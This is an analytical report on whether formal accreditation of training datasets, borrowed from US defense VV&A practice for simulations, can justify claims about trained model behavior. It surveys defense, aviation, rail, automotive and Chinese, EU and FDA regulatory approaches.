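# Could formal accreditation of training datasets support claims about model behavior?

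## What does accreditation mean when the defense department applies it to simulations?

Accreditation is an official decision that something is acceptable for one specific purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) applies it to computer simulations. Before officials may rely on a simulated missile flight or air battle to make a decision about a weapon, a named authority has to accept that simulation for that use. Engineers have since proposed a similar check for training datasets, the collections of examples from which developers build AI models. The proposal is appealing because inspectors can examine a dataset directly, while the inner workings of a trained model are hard to read. But people care about a dataset mostly because of what the finished model will do. How far approval of the data supports conclusions about the model depends partly on what accreditation means in its original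 setting and partly on how machine learning turns data into behavior.

### Datasets, models and generalization

In machine learning a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A program runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired outputs, shifts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The examples are the training dataset. The function with its final parameter values is the trained model, and it runs without the dataset: all that remains of the data is their effect on the parameters. Generalization is how the model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Nearly every input in real use is new, so generalization is most of what a developer wants from training. (Simulation engineers also say "model", for any physical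 or mathematical representation of a thing. Here "simulation" covers theirs, and "model" means the trained kind.)

This report uses two hypothetical systems as examples throughout. One is a classifier that labels aerial photographs of vehicles as car, bus, truck or armored vehicle. Its training dataset is a few hundred thousand photographs, each labeled by a person. The other is a general chat assistant. Its developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case one of good answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's own attempts and the scores are used to adjust the model. The classifier has a narrow job and one dataset that a team could plausibly look through, whereas the assistant has no fixed job and several datasets.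 Some of the material for the assistant's last stage of training doesn't exist until the model produces it.

### The procedure, step by step

*Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000) traces the defense policy to a 1994 directive, which the Department of Defense (DoD) followed in 1996 with Instruction 5000.61. DoD reissued the instruction on September 17, 2024 (DoD, 2024). It governs verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) for simulations and their "associated data", such as the terrain maps or drag figures that a simulation uses.

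The procedure starts with a written statement of the specific intended use. DoD wants the statement to cover the class of problem (such as a fielding decision or a trade-off study), how the user will apply the simulation (such as with real hardware or people in the loop, or as a large batch of randomized runs), and the kinds of output the user will look at. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of weapons, gives a sample statement in its older guidance, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*. The sample is for an invented "Big Weapon Model" that estimates the miss distance between weapon and target in support of one named test. It also records as a limitation that the simulation leaves out enemy countermeasures, so every scenario takes place in a clear environment.

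The next step is to set the accreditation criteria, the standards that the simulation must meet for that use. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how a Navy VV&A office derives them, using the example of a simulator that trains operators of a new surface-to-air missile system. The trainer is hypothetical, but its figures come from real tests. The danger is negative training. Operators will fire at real targets they cannot hit if the simulated missile's range is too long, and will let reachable targets go if it is too short. The office uses that danger to set both the criteria and the amount of evidence it requires. It wants a lot of evidence if a mistake could kill someone, and can accept less if later training would correct the mistake.

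Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A program that faithfully implements a wrong theory of air resistance passes verification but fails validation. Validation compares the simulation against what DoD calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing simulated, such as records of test firings or established physics.

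The comparison seldom gives a clear result. In Hall and Turner's example, a real missile and a simulated one both steered toward the target and missed. Comparing only the outcomes would have hidden large differences, because the simulated miss distance was half the real one and the flight paths were very different. Hall and Turner traced part of the gap to errors in the simulated autopilot. They also found that the real missile's accelerometers had recorded implausible noise between two and five seconds into the flight, so the simulation was more believable than the measurement for those seconds. Whether the remaining error matters depends on the use. A simulation used for training may only need to place shots correctly inside or outside the missile's launch envelope and get the flight time about right. Where test data are scarce or bad, the office compares the simulation with a trusted one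 or asks experts whether its behavior looks right. Hall and Turner think experts have to make the final judgment in almost every case, even with plentiful data.

The accreditation authority, the person or organization responsible for approving the simulation for the stated use, then decides. Hall and Turner list the possible decisions as full accreditation, accreditation with limitations, accreditation with modifications, and refusal. Youngblood and colleagues call accreditation "a management judgment", which seems the right description. The authority weighs the evidence against the consequences of being wrong and accepts the remaining risk.

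DoD also sets a minimum for the paperwork. The file must identify:

- who did the work, and when;
- the version of the simulation and of any associated data;
- the intended use, the requirements and the criteria;
- the sources and dates of the data;
- the verification and validation activities and their results, with assumptions, limitations and risks;
- the authority, and the decision it made.

An accreditation decision covers only the version and intended use it lists, so a claim that a simulation is accredited is incomplete without both. DOT&E's older guidance requires an existing simulation to be verified, validated and accredited again for each new use, although earlier work can shorten the process.

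### Stricter rules for operational tests

In an operational test, ordinary military users operate a weapon under realistic conditions. Sometimes a simulation has to supply results that live testing can't, because the enemy system is unavailable or the scenario is too large or too dangerous. On December 9, 2024, DoD issued *DoD Manual 5000.102*, which sets VV&A rules for those cases. It makes the agency that runs the operational test, not the simulation's builder, the accreditation authority. That agency must write down its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty in the results it will tolerate. It must accredit the simulation before the runs whose results will be used in the evaluation, unless DOT&E grants a waiver to a program under its oversight.

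Most of the added demands concern live data. Testers must match conditions between the live test and the simulation across as much of the operating range as possible. They must also justify the number of trials in advance, for example with a power analysis, which calculates the smallest sample that could reveal an effect of a given size. Because a simulation can be valid in some conditions but not others, they must name any conditions that might affect the results but that they will not vary. They must not validate a simulation with data used "to create, fit, or train it", because agreement with such data would mainly show that the fitting had worked.

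DoD allows testers to extrapolate to conditions without live data, relying on physical law or other well-established knowledge, as long as they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. They must discuss the results in the context of those limitations, and in some instances the lack of live data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. DoD also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which more samples reduce, from systematic uncertainty, an unknown but constant error that more samples don't reduce.

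### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment, for example, runs the aircraft's own mission software alongside simulated weapons and enemy systems, for scenarios that test ranges cannot reproduce. The F-35 program could not finish initial operational testing without the simulation, and it needed those tests before a decision on full-rate production.

In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Ludwigson (2022) attributed part of the trouble to a change of developer. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, was originally going to develop the simulator. In August 2017 the program office judged the company's proposal too expensive and gave the work to the Navy, which then ran into technical problems. Three years later, the program office found that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft's capabilities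 and barred it from further testing until it was fixed (GAO, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, 2021). In December 2021 GAO counted 54 open technical issues, 32 of which the program had to fix before using the simulator.

By then the open-air trials were over, and the 64 simulated trials that remained made up 42 percent of the required mission trials, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2022. That October, must-fix deficiencies were down to two, and the accreditation authority rated 74 percent of the evidence packages for individual components as likely to pass. Checking that the components interacted correctly was harder and still under way. The Air Force's operational test center, AFOTEC, credits the final push to a "non-traditional VV&A approach" that the F-35 test team recommended in late 2022. Members of the test team joined the VV&A team and took over management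 of the simulator program. This sped up the work, but it also meant that the people waiting to use the simulator were helping to produce the evidence for approving it.

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on September 1, 2023. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements that were still open at the time, including some in the aircraft model, the battlespace and the threat systems. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged that the tests would be adequate, and let them proceed. The team flew all 64 trials that month, finishing on September 21. DOT&E issued its report in February 2024, and full-rate production was approved in March, more than a decade later than originally planned.

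Outsiders can hardly tell whether the decision to accredit was a good one, because the test report is classified. DOT&E's director later wrote that the simulator had "enabled adequate testing of the F-35", while noting that the office had championed its development. The 65 open deficiencies do not settle the question, because the authority's job is to weigh known faults, and it can reasonably accept those that do not affect the intended use. The case does show that a simulator can be accredited with a long list of faults that everyone involved knew about.

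The approval also lasted, in effect, only until the next version of the aircraft's software, which requires a new aircraft model in the simulator. That model needs its own verification, validation and accreditation. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024 listed fiscal 2026 as the planned date for that accreditation. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* moved the date to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

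### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

A well-known objection is that the terms used in VV&A imply too much. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that no one can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Verification in this sense is possible in a closed system such as formal logic, where every component is known. Modelers of an open system, such as groundwater under a waste site, have a limited number of measurements and fill the gaps with assumptions.

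When a prediction fails, the modeler cannot be sure which assumption was wrong. A successful prediction does not prove the model right, because two errors may have cancelled out or a quite different model might have produced the same output. A model that matches past data may also fail to match future data, since the system itself may change. Oreskes and her coauthors accepted that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree, but they objected to calling models "verified" or "validated" because these labels lead the public and policymakers to think the models are true.

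Part of the dispute is about words. In DoD's usage, verification means conformity to a specification, which people can check, and validation concerns a "degree" of accuracy relative to a use. Hall and Turner do not discuss the 1994 paper, but their account of practice works as a reply to it. They describe verification and validation as gradually shining light on a simulation, in contrast to an "on/off" switch, and accreditation as a decision that there is enough light to proceed or to change the plan. On this account, people have to claim that relying on the simulation for this purpose carries an acceptable risk, but not that the simulation is true.

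This reply seems right, but it concedes most of what the critics wanted. The missile that missed for partly the wrong reasons is an example of their cancelling-errors problem. The Navy office's remedy, taking the simulation apart and testing the pieces, reduces that problem without removing it. DoD's caution about conditions without live data amounts to a similar concession about the future. Accreditation is still a defensible procedure for making decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't certify that a simulation is correct, and the same would be true for an accredited dataset.

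### Four kinds of claim

When DoD accredits a simulation, the evidence concerns the outputs of the same version that officials will use. Accrediting a training dataset would mean approving the data used to train a model, rather than the model that people will use. Inferring the model's behavior from the approved data requires a further premise about the training process, and how much that premise must establish depends on the claim. A behavior claim is a statement about what a trained model will or will not do, and three of the four kinds of claim below are behavior claims.

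1. *The data have a stated property.* At most 1 percent of the classifier's photographs carry a wrong label. The assistant's fine-tuning dataset contains no instructions for making nerve agents.
2. *The model performs well on average in the conditions the data represent.* The classifier labels 95 percent of new photographs correctly when they come from the same regions, seasons and cameras as the training photographs. The assistant answers most questions correctly when they resemble those in its training data.
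3. *The model performs well in other conditions.* The classifier keeps its accuracy over snow, though all its training photographs date from summer. The assistant is as reliable in a language that its training data barely include. Researchers call such a difference between the conditions the data represent and those of actual use a distribution shift.
4. *The model will not show a given unwanted behavior.* The classifier never labels a school bus as an armored vehicle. The assistant never explains how to make a nerve agent, however a user phrases the request.

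A claim about the data alone is close to verification, because an inspector can compare the dataset with its specification before any model exists. A claim about average performance in familiar conditions is closer to validation, and DoD bans validating a simulation with the data that trained it. If that ban applied to the classifier, its training photographs could not count as validation evidence, however good they were, and the evaluators would need new photographs.

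Predicting how a model will perform in other conditions is a form of extrapolation. DoD lets simulation engineers extrapolate when physical law supports it. Air resistance, for example, works the same way over a range where nobody has fired a missile. But no comparable law lets engineers predict whether a classifier that learned to tell trucks from buses in summer can also do so in snow. Youngblood and colleagues described this problem in 2000, when neural networks, the family to which nearly all current AI models belong, were a minor concern for defense simulation. They wrote that such systems do not lend themselves to logical assessment and that evaluators can only assess how they perform in particular applications, which makes it hard to predict whether they will perform acceptably in untested situations.

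The claim that a behavior will never occur has the weakest counterpart in VV&A, which mostly deals with degrees of accuracy. DOT&E's list of common pitfalls does include averaging validation results across conditions instead of reporting where the simulation is valid and where it is not. An average can't support a claim of "never", because even if the assistant refused in a million ordinary conversations, one odd phrasing that drew out the recipe would refute the claim.

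## Who has proposed certifying training datasets, and what would they check?

Defense analysts, railway and aerospace engineers, car industry suppliers and an aviation regulator have all proposed approving training datasets. They largely agree on what inspectors should check, especially whether the labels are correct and whether the data covers the conditions in which the model will be used, but they disagree about whether anyone can finish checking a dataset before a model exists. The US Department of Defense, whose procedure for simulations inspired some of these proposals, tests AI systems under rules that do not count training data as evidence of performance.

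### Defense proposals

The proposal closest to VV&A comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that works for the Pentagon. In *Data Verification Validation and Accreditation for AI Enabled Capabilities*, Haga, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that existing frameworks for data VV&A apply to AI too. DoD's instruction on simulations already covers their associated data. Checking whether a terrain map suits a particular simulation, for example, is a kind of data VV&A. Haga and colleagues want data that are "consistent, correct and representative for the intended use". They call such data critical to whether an AI system works, but they don't claim that good data are enough. They complain that people often apply data VV&A ad hoc, which may limit how much it helps developers and testers.

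The Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons and ammunition, has proposed a stricter requirement. In a set of slides titled *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Schumeg and Werner (2023) wrote that a dataset must be "complete and certified" before anyone trains a model on it. They did not name who would certify it. They listed finding certified data among the center's challenges, and the center was still working out how to verify and validate data for safety-critical weapon functions.

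Two contractor teams were working on those means under a six-month research effort. One relied on data cards and model cards, which are short standard documents that describe a dataset or a model, and the other on explicit measurements. The example products include six measures of data quality. (A "feature" here is any recorded input value, such as the altitude of a photograph, and a "target" is the label that the model should predict.)

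- **Consistent representation:** the dataset does not record the same thing in several ways, such as "bus" and "coach".
- **Completeness:** few feature values are missing.
- **Feature accuracy:** recorded feature values are close to the true ones.
- **Target accuracy:** labels are close to the true ones.
- **Uniqueness:** few samples are duplicates.
- **Target balance:** the classes appear in suitable proportions.

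The six measures were research products, not an Army requirement. A program can compute most of them from the data file alone, but the two accuracy measures require someone to find out what was in the photograph. None of the six compares the dataset with the place where the weapon will operate. The vehicle classifier's summer photographs could do well on every measure even if none showed a snowy road. Schumeg and Werner's development plan also has a separate approval step for the trained model after testing, so they evidently did not expect certified data to be enough to approve the model.

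### Comparing the data with the conditions of use

That missing comparison is central to *Sufficiency of training data*, practical guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson from the University of York's program on assuring autonomous systems. It lists four properties a dataset should have: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. A dataset of German road signs is not relevant for a car that will drive in Britain. A complete dataset has suitable combinations of features. An animal dataset is incomplete if one kind of animal nearly always appears against one kind of background, since a model could learn the background instead of the animal. Balance concerns proportions inside the dataset, such as the number of examples per class. Accuracy covers faulty sensors as well as wrong labels.

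"Complete" means something different here than in the Army's example measures. A file can have every field filled in and still contain no night scenes, so anyone who reads that a dataset passed a completeness check needs to know which kind of gap the inspectors looked for.

Carmakers can work from ISO/PAS 8800, a published specification in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapts existing safety standards for road vehicles to machine learning. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists nine safety properties for data from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence, for example, means that information must not leak between datasets. Developers break this rule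 when they split consecutive frames of one video between the training and test datasets, because the model is then tested on near-copies of images it was trained on.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO particularly emphasizes a two-way link between each safety requirement for the AI system and the matching requirements for the dataset. An inspector should be able to start from "detect pedestrians at night" and find the images that serve it, or start from a requirement for night images and find out why it exists.

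Abbaspour and colleagues give sample dataset requirements with rules for passing and failing. One requires at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images passes if all are annotated and fails if only 9,500 are. That is easy to verify, but it doesn't show how the minimum of 10,000 was chosen. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. That assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves while a driver stands ready to take over. If nobody has set the error rate, it can't be used to work out how many images are needed.

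### From an intended use to a list of requirements

The most explicit method for deriving dataset requirements comes from rail. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, worked on a system that reads trackside light signals from a camera image, a job that train drivers do now. The team, from companies including Safran, Thales and the French railway SNCF, proposed three documents:

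- a definition standard, which collects general good practice (about 50 recommendations in its first version);
- a requirement specification, which states what the dataset for this particular system must contain;
- a verification plan, which gives a procedure for checking each requirement, either as a program or as instructions for human inspectors.

They want engineers to write the verification plan before anyone creates the dataset, because some checks need information that the images lack. Shadows and glare, for instance, depend on the height of the sun. A program can calculate that height from an image's time and GPS position, but only if the camera system recorded them. The program then sorts the images into bands of sun height and compares the proportion in each band with the specification. The error in any band must not exceed 10 percent.

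Picard and colleagues set three criteria for dataset requirements. Validity means every example pairs an input with the output the system's specification calls for. Completeness means the data represent all the conditions the system can be expected to encounter. Innocuity means the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, unless the developers can show that anything extra is harmless.

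Completeness is difficult because someone has to decide which conditions matter. If the system must work day and night, light level clearly belongs in the specification, but nobody is likely to mention the phase of the moon. Train drivers know that speed affects how well they can read a signal, so speed is listed, but temperature might affect an algorithm even though it makes no difference to a driver. Since the system's only input is an image, Picard and colleagues propose following the light from the signal to the sensor and listing everything along the way that could change the picture, including rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the image.

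The same method works for the vehicle classifier. Suppose its intended use is to count cars, buses, trucks and armored vehicles on the roads of one region, in summer daylight, from a drone with one type of camera flying at 300 to 1,500 meters. A human analyst checks every "armored vehicle" label before anyone acts on it. Some dataset requirements follow directly from this intended use. Others come from tracing the light from the sun to the vehicle, then through the air and the lens to the stored file.

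| Starting point | Dataset requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies in summer daylight | Photographs fall into five bands of sun height, in the proportions expected in use | A program calculates sun height from time and position |
| It flies at 300 to 1,500 meters with one type of camera | All photographs come from that type of camera, spread over three altitude bands | A program reads the flight logs |
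| Light reflected from the ground changes how a vehicle looks | Each type of vehicle appears on asphalt, gravel, soil and grass | People label the ground and a program counts the combinations |
| Users rely on the counts for each type | At most 1 percent of labels are wrong | Inspectors relabel a random sample |
| Someone might fire on a bus that the classifier calls an armored vehicle | Buses, including school buses, appear from every angle and partly hidden by trees | A program counts them and specialists look for gaps |
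| Testers will need photographs unlike those used in training | No flight supplies photographs to both the training and test datasets | A program compares flight numbers |

Inspectors could carry out all of these checks before anyone trains a model. But the checks are limited by the table's first column, which contains only what somebody thought of. If every photograph of an armored vehicle came from an army base covered in pale gravel, the dataset would fail, because the table requires each type of vehicle on each kind of ground. But if a single drone with a slightly scratched lens took all the photographs of armored vehicles, the dataset could pass every check, and a model could learn to recognize the scratch.

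### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most developed scheme, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. EASA set it out in a March 2024 concept paper, the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. The scheme aims to give confidence that an AI system behaves as intended and that the trained model generalizes well enough and copes with disturbances. Data checks are one part of the process, which also covers the training procedure and tests of both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.

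EASA expects a company applying for approval to write down requirements for all training, validation and test data. (Machine-learning developers use a "validation dataset" to compare versions of a model during development, which is not validation in DoD's sense.) The requirements cover relevance to the intended use, origin, annotation, accuracy, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of the three datasets from one another. The company must then check the data against these requirements at each step.

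EASA suggests one way to check completeness, which is to divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the data in each. For the vehicle classifier, four types of vehicle, five bands of sun height, three of altitude and four kinds of ground make 240 boxes. At 200 photographs per box, the developer needs 48,000, which a dataset of a few hundred thousand could easily supply. Adding four kinds of weather and five camera angles raises the count to 4,800 boxes and 960,000 photographs, more than the whole dataset. EASA notes that some conditions, such as the backgrounds of images, do not divide into boxes. It expects assessing completeness to take extensive expert judgment in most cases, much as Hall and Turner found for simulations.

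EASA also considers verification of the datasets complete only when the model has passed its own verification on the hardware that will run it. Work on the data check can start earlier, since development is iterative. If tests reveal a weakness, the developer may have to correct or extend the data and train again. The developer may also need a new test dataset, because the old one is no longer independent once it has guided the repair. This is hard to reconcile with the Armaments Center's rule that a dataset be complete and certified before training. EASA's order seems more realistic, because developers often learn what their data lacked only when a model fails.

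EASA (2026) has proposed expanding the scheme in a third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments on it until August 12. The matching industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, formed a joint committee in 2019 to draft it, under the names ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025. That month the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

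### Where the dataset fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. It starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, an analysis or an inspection record to support it. It should also explain why the smaller claims together justify the larger one. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step instead of responding to a general impression.

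For the vehicle classifier, the top claim is that using it to count vehicles in this region in summer daylight carries an acceptable risk. Part of the support has nothing to do with data. The analyst must catch wrong "armored vehicle" labels, and the drone's operators must keep within the stated conditions. Another part is a behavior claim: the classifier labels at least 95 percent of new photographs correctly in those conditions. A developer who wanted to support that claim with an approved dataset would need three further claims:

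- The dataset meets its specification. The evidence is the results of the checks in the table.
- The specification covers every condition that matters. The evidence is the analysis of the light's path and a review by experts.
- Training a model in this way on a dataset that meets this specification produces a classifier that is at least 95 percent accurate in those conditions.

The last claim infers the model's behavior from its data, and inspecting the photographs cannot establish it. Evidence for it might come from learning theory, or from the track record of earlier models that the same team trained in the same way on similar data. The developer could also test the new classifier on several thousand photographs not used in training, but that test would support the 95 percent claim directly, without any argument about the training data.

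In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue that certifiers mainly need the model itself and a "certification set" of test data that the developers have never seen. Two of them worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Certification rules for aircraft software require developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody writes a model's parameters by hand, so developers can trace a requirement to them only through the training data. But many different models can come from the same data. Durand and colleagues recommend careful records of the training data as good internal practice, but think these may be less critical to certification.

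They demonstrate the approach on a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The model was trained on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones, and the certification set contained 3,488 real images from nine other flights. The permitted failure rate was 1 in 10,000 approaches, but a search of simulated approaches gave an estimate of 58 in 10,000. They had deliberately cut the search short to show what a developer should do after a bad result, so the estimate is not a fair measure of the detector. One remedy is to improve the model in the conditions where it fails. Another is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, a limit that a developer can find only by running the model, not by inspecting the training images.

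Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, also hold that certifiers have to certify the application's behavior. They would issue separate findings on the data, the training process and the model in operation. Their example is a malware detector that had to keep working when attackers disguised their software. The training data passed because a search found no data poisoning, which is the deliberate planting of harmful examples. The training process failed because it included neither of two techniques that make models harder to fool. The model also failed, catching none of the disguised malware samples when it was supposed to catch more than 95 percent.

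The example shows that a dataset can pass an inspection even though the model trained on it is useless for its purpose. It is less clear what the example shows about data inspection in general, because the inspectors looked only for poisoning. They might have rejected the dataset if they had also required it to contain disguised samples. Anisetti and colleagues treat training on such samples as part of the process, though whether it belongs to the process or the data is partly a choice of how to classify it. They still think the separate findings help users understand why a model fails, and in this example the missing techniques explained the result.

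### DoD's rules for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers testing of systems that contain AI, requires verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) for simulations that supplement live tests, but sets out no accreditation step for datasets. Datasets need a management plan, a record of their preparation, quality and limitations, and data cards that describe how people collected, processed and used them. DoD also says that training data should be representative of operations.

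It also bars the use of training datasets to evaluate operational performance. Developers may use a validation dataset to tune the model and may share a test dataset with the testers, but the testers also keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see. This independent dataset must share no examples with the other datasets, and it must include familiar conditions, unfamiliar ones and the possibility of erroneous inputs. The separation closely resembles DoD's rule that nobody may validate a simulation with the data used to build it. DoD adds a reason that has no close parallel in ordinary simulation, which is that training several times on the same inputs may produce different models, so testers have to account for that variation.

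Program managers must still give testers access to the training data, and testers must describe how the training and validation datasets relate to the test datasets. DoD suggests calculating how similar the test dataset is to the training dataset as one possible measure of whether a test is adequate. If testers know that the vehicle classifier was trained on few images of buses on grass, they know where to look for failures. This may be the most valuable thing a well-documented dataset offers them, and it doesn't require anyone to certify the data.

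The Department of Defense focuses these rules on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them have matured, so the rules cover the vehicle classifier but not the chat assistant. The road-vehicle specification covers learning with and without labels, which also leaves out the assistant's last stage of training.

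The assistant poses a deeper problem for these schemes, because they all derive the dataset's contents from a bounded use. An engineer can list the conditions to cover for "summer daylight in one region", but not for "answer whatever people ask". A developer could still require that the fine-tuning dataset contain no instructions for making nerve agents, but would have no comparable way to say when that dataset was complete.

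### How far does the comparison with simulations hold?

Hall and Turner could compare a simulated missile's flight path with a real one and ask why they differed. Evaluators can't make that kind of comparison for a training dataset alone, because it produces no outputs until someone trains a model on it.

The comparison holds in one respect, which is that inspectors can check photographs and labels against the world they represent. They can check whether a vehicle was really a bus, or whether the mix of vehicles matches the traffic on the region's roads. This is validation much as DoD understands it, and it resembles what simulation engineers do with terrain maps and drag figures. But a drag figure enters a known equation, so an engineer can work out how much an error in it would change the missile's range, and therefore how accurate it has to be. Picard and colleagues make the same point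 about airport maps for aircraft. How precisely a runway's position must be known depends on the precision the flight path needs and on the algorithms that compute the path. In machine learning, the algorithm itself comes from the data, which makes such tolerances much harder to derive.

Because a dataset has no outputs to test, two of the proposals rely on a model. Abbaspour and colleagues would validate a dataset partly through performance measures and tests of driving scenarios, and EASA completes its data check only after the model has passed. This is sensible, but the outputs come from one particular model. If an official accredited the vehicle dataset because one classifier trained on it performed well, another developer could still train a worse classifier on the same photographs by using different settings.

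Supporters of dataset certification reasonably answer that a training dataset is more like a specification or source code than a simulation. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data encode the requirements for the model. Picard and colleagues observe that for some tasks, pairs of inputs and outputs are the only specification available. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what separates a truck from a bus. Picard and colleagues also compare the role of training data to that of binary code in conventional software. Source code also does nothing until a compiler turns it into a program, but reviewers still read it because they can find mistakes that tests might miss. On this view, training is a kind of compilation, and inspecting the data makes as much sense as reviewing code.

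That is a sound reason to inspect training data, but it does less to support conclusions about behavior. A programming language defines what each statement means, so two correct compilers will turn the same well-defined program into software that does the same thing. Training has no equivalent rules. A dataset labels a few hundred thousand photographs, and the training process determines how the model labels all others. If all the photographs of armored vehicles, and only those, were taken through a scratched lens, a model could fit the examples by detecting either the vehicles or the scratch, and nothing in the dataset determines which it will learn. Such a dataset violates the innocuity condition, but inspectors would notice only if they thought to look for scratches.

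Aircraft certifiers consider tests as well as source code. Durand and colleagues explain that developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results of those tests. If training data are a kind of source code, certifiers following the same practice would inspect the data and then test the model.

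## What do existing laws and standards already require of training data?

China and the European Union both regulate the data behind some AI systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed to do so for AI used in drug applications. None of them accepts a check of the data in place of a test of the model. China sets the most explicit limits. The EU's AI Act sets broad criteria, but the technical standard for measuring whether data meets them is unfinished. A second EU law introduces quality labels for health datasets. The FDA's proposal is the most similar to VV&A because it borrows directly from simulation engineering.

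| Regime | Subject of the check | Who checks | Pass mark | What a pass shows about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654 | Prohibited content, sources, consent | The developer; regulators and outside assessors can use the same methods | At most 5 percent prohibited content per source; at least 96 percent acceptable in a manual sample | Nothing by itself, because outputs have their own test |
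| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Relevance, representativeness, errors, gaps, bias | Usually the developer | No number | Only that the data rules are met |
| European Health Data Space | Documentation, technical quality, coverage | The organization that holds the data | No number in the law | Nothing, because no model is involved |
| FDA draft framework | Whether data are relevant and reliable, and how the model performs | The drug company, with FDA review | Agreed case by case | Part of the evidence that its output is credible for one use |

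### China's numerical limits

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It would apply to the chat assistant but not to the vehicle classifier. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but officials use this one in the filing and registration of services that could shape public opinion. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

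A developer must sample each data source before collecting from it, and sample the collected data afterward. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, and the result depends on how the developer defines the source. For example, a forum with a million pages passes if 40,000 of them (4 percent) are unacceptable, but those 40,000 pages would fail if they were on a separate domain. The developer must also filter everything it keeps, using methods such as keywords, classification models and human spot checks.

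The source check covers 29 types of content, including discrimination, privacy violations and breaches of intellectual property. A group headed "socialist core values" includes terrorism and pornography, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the national image. Political censorship is therefore part of what counts as safety. Weapon recipes are not a named type, though a catch-all for legally prohibited content might include them. Someone outside China could therefore infer something about a dataset's political content from a pass, but little about whether it contained recipes for weapons such as nerve agents.

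Appendix B of the standard gives reference methods for assessing compliance. To check the filtering, assessors draw at least 4,000 random items from each type of data, such as text or images, and inspect them by hand. At least 96 percent must be acceptable. They also run software over at least 10 percent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent. If the assistant's fine-tuning dataset had 100,000 conversations, a 4 percent failure rate would mean 4,000 unacceptable ones. (How closely a sample reflects the whole dataset is a further, mathematical question.)

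The rules are stricter for data that people or programs have annotated for training. Reviewers sample every batch and must discard the whole batch if they find any illegal or unhealthy content. When the annotations are meant to make the model safer, a reviewer must approve every item.

The model must also pass its own test, however clean its training data is. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, which are the 29 already mentioned plus inaccurate content and unhelpful content in services such as medical information. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent, and at least 300 that it should answer, of which it may refuse at most 5 percent. The questions it should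 answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss those subjects.

These averages can hide a model's failure on a single topic. The bank needs only 50 questions about terrorism among its 2,000. A model that promoted terrorism in all 50 answers and answered everything else acceptably would score about 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test, since terrorism may account for only 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank. DOT&E warns simulation testers about this problem with averages.

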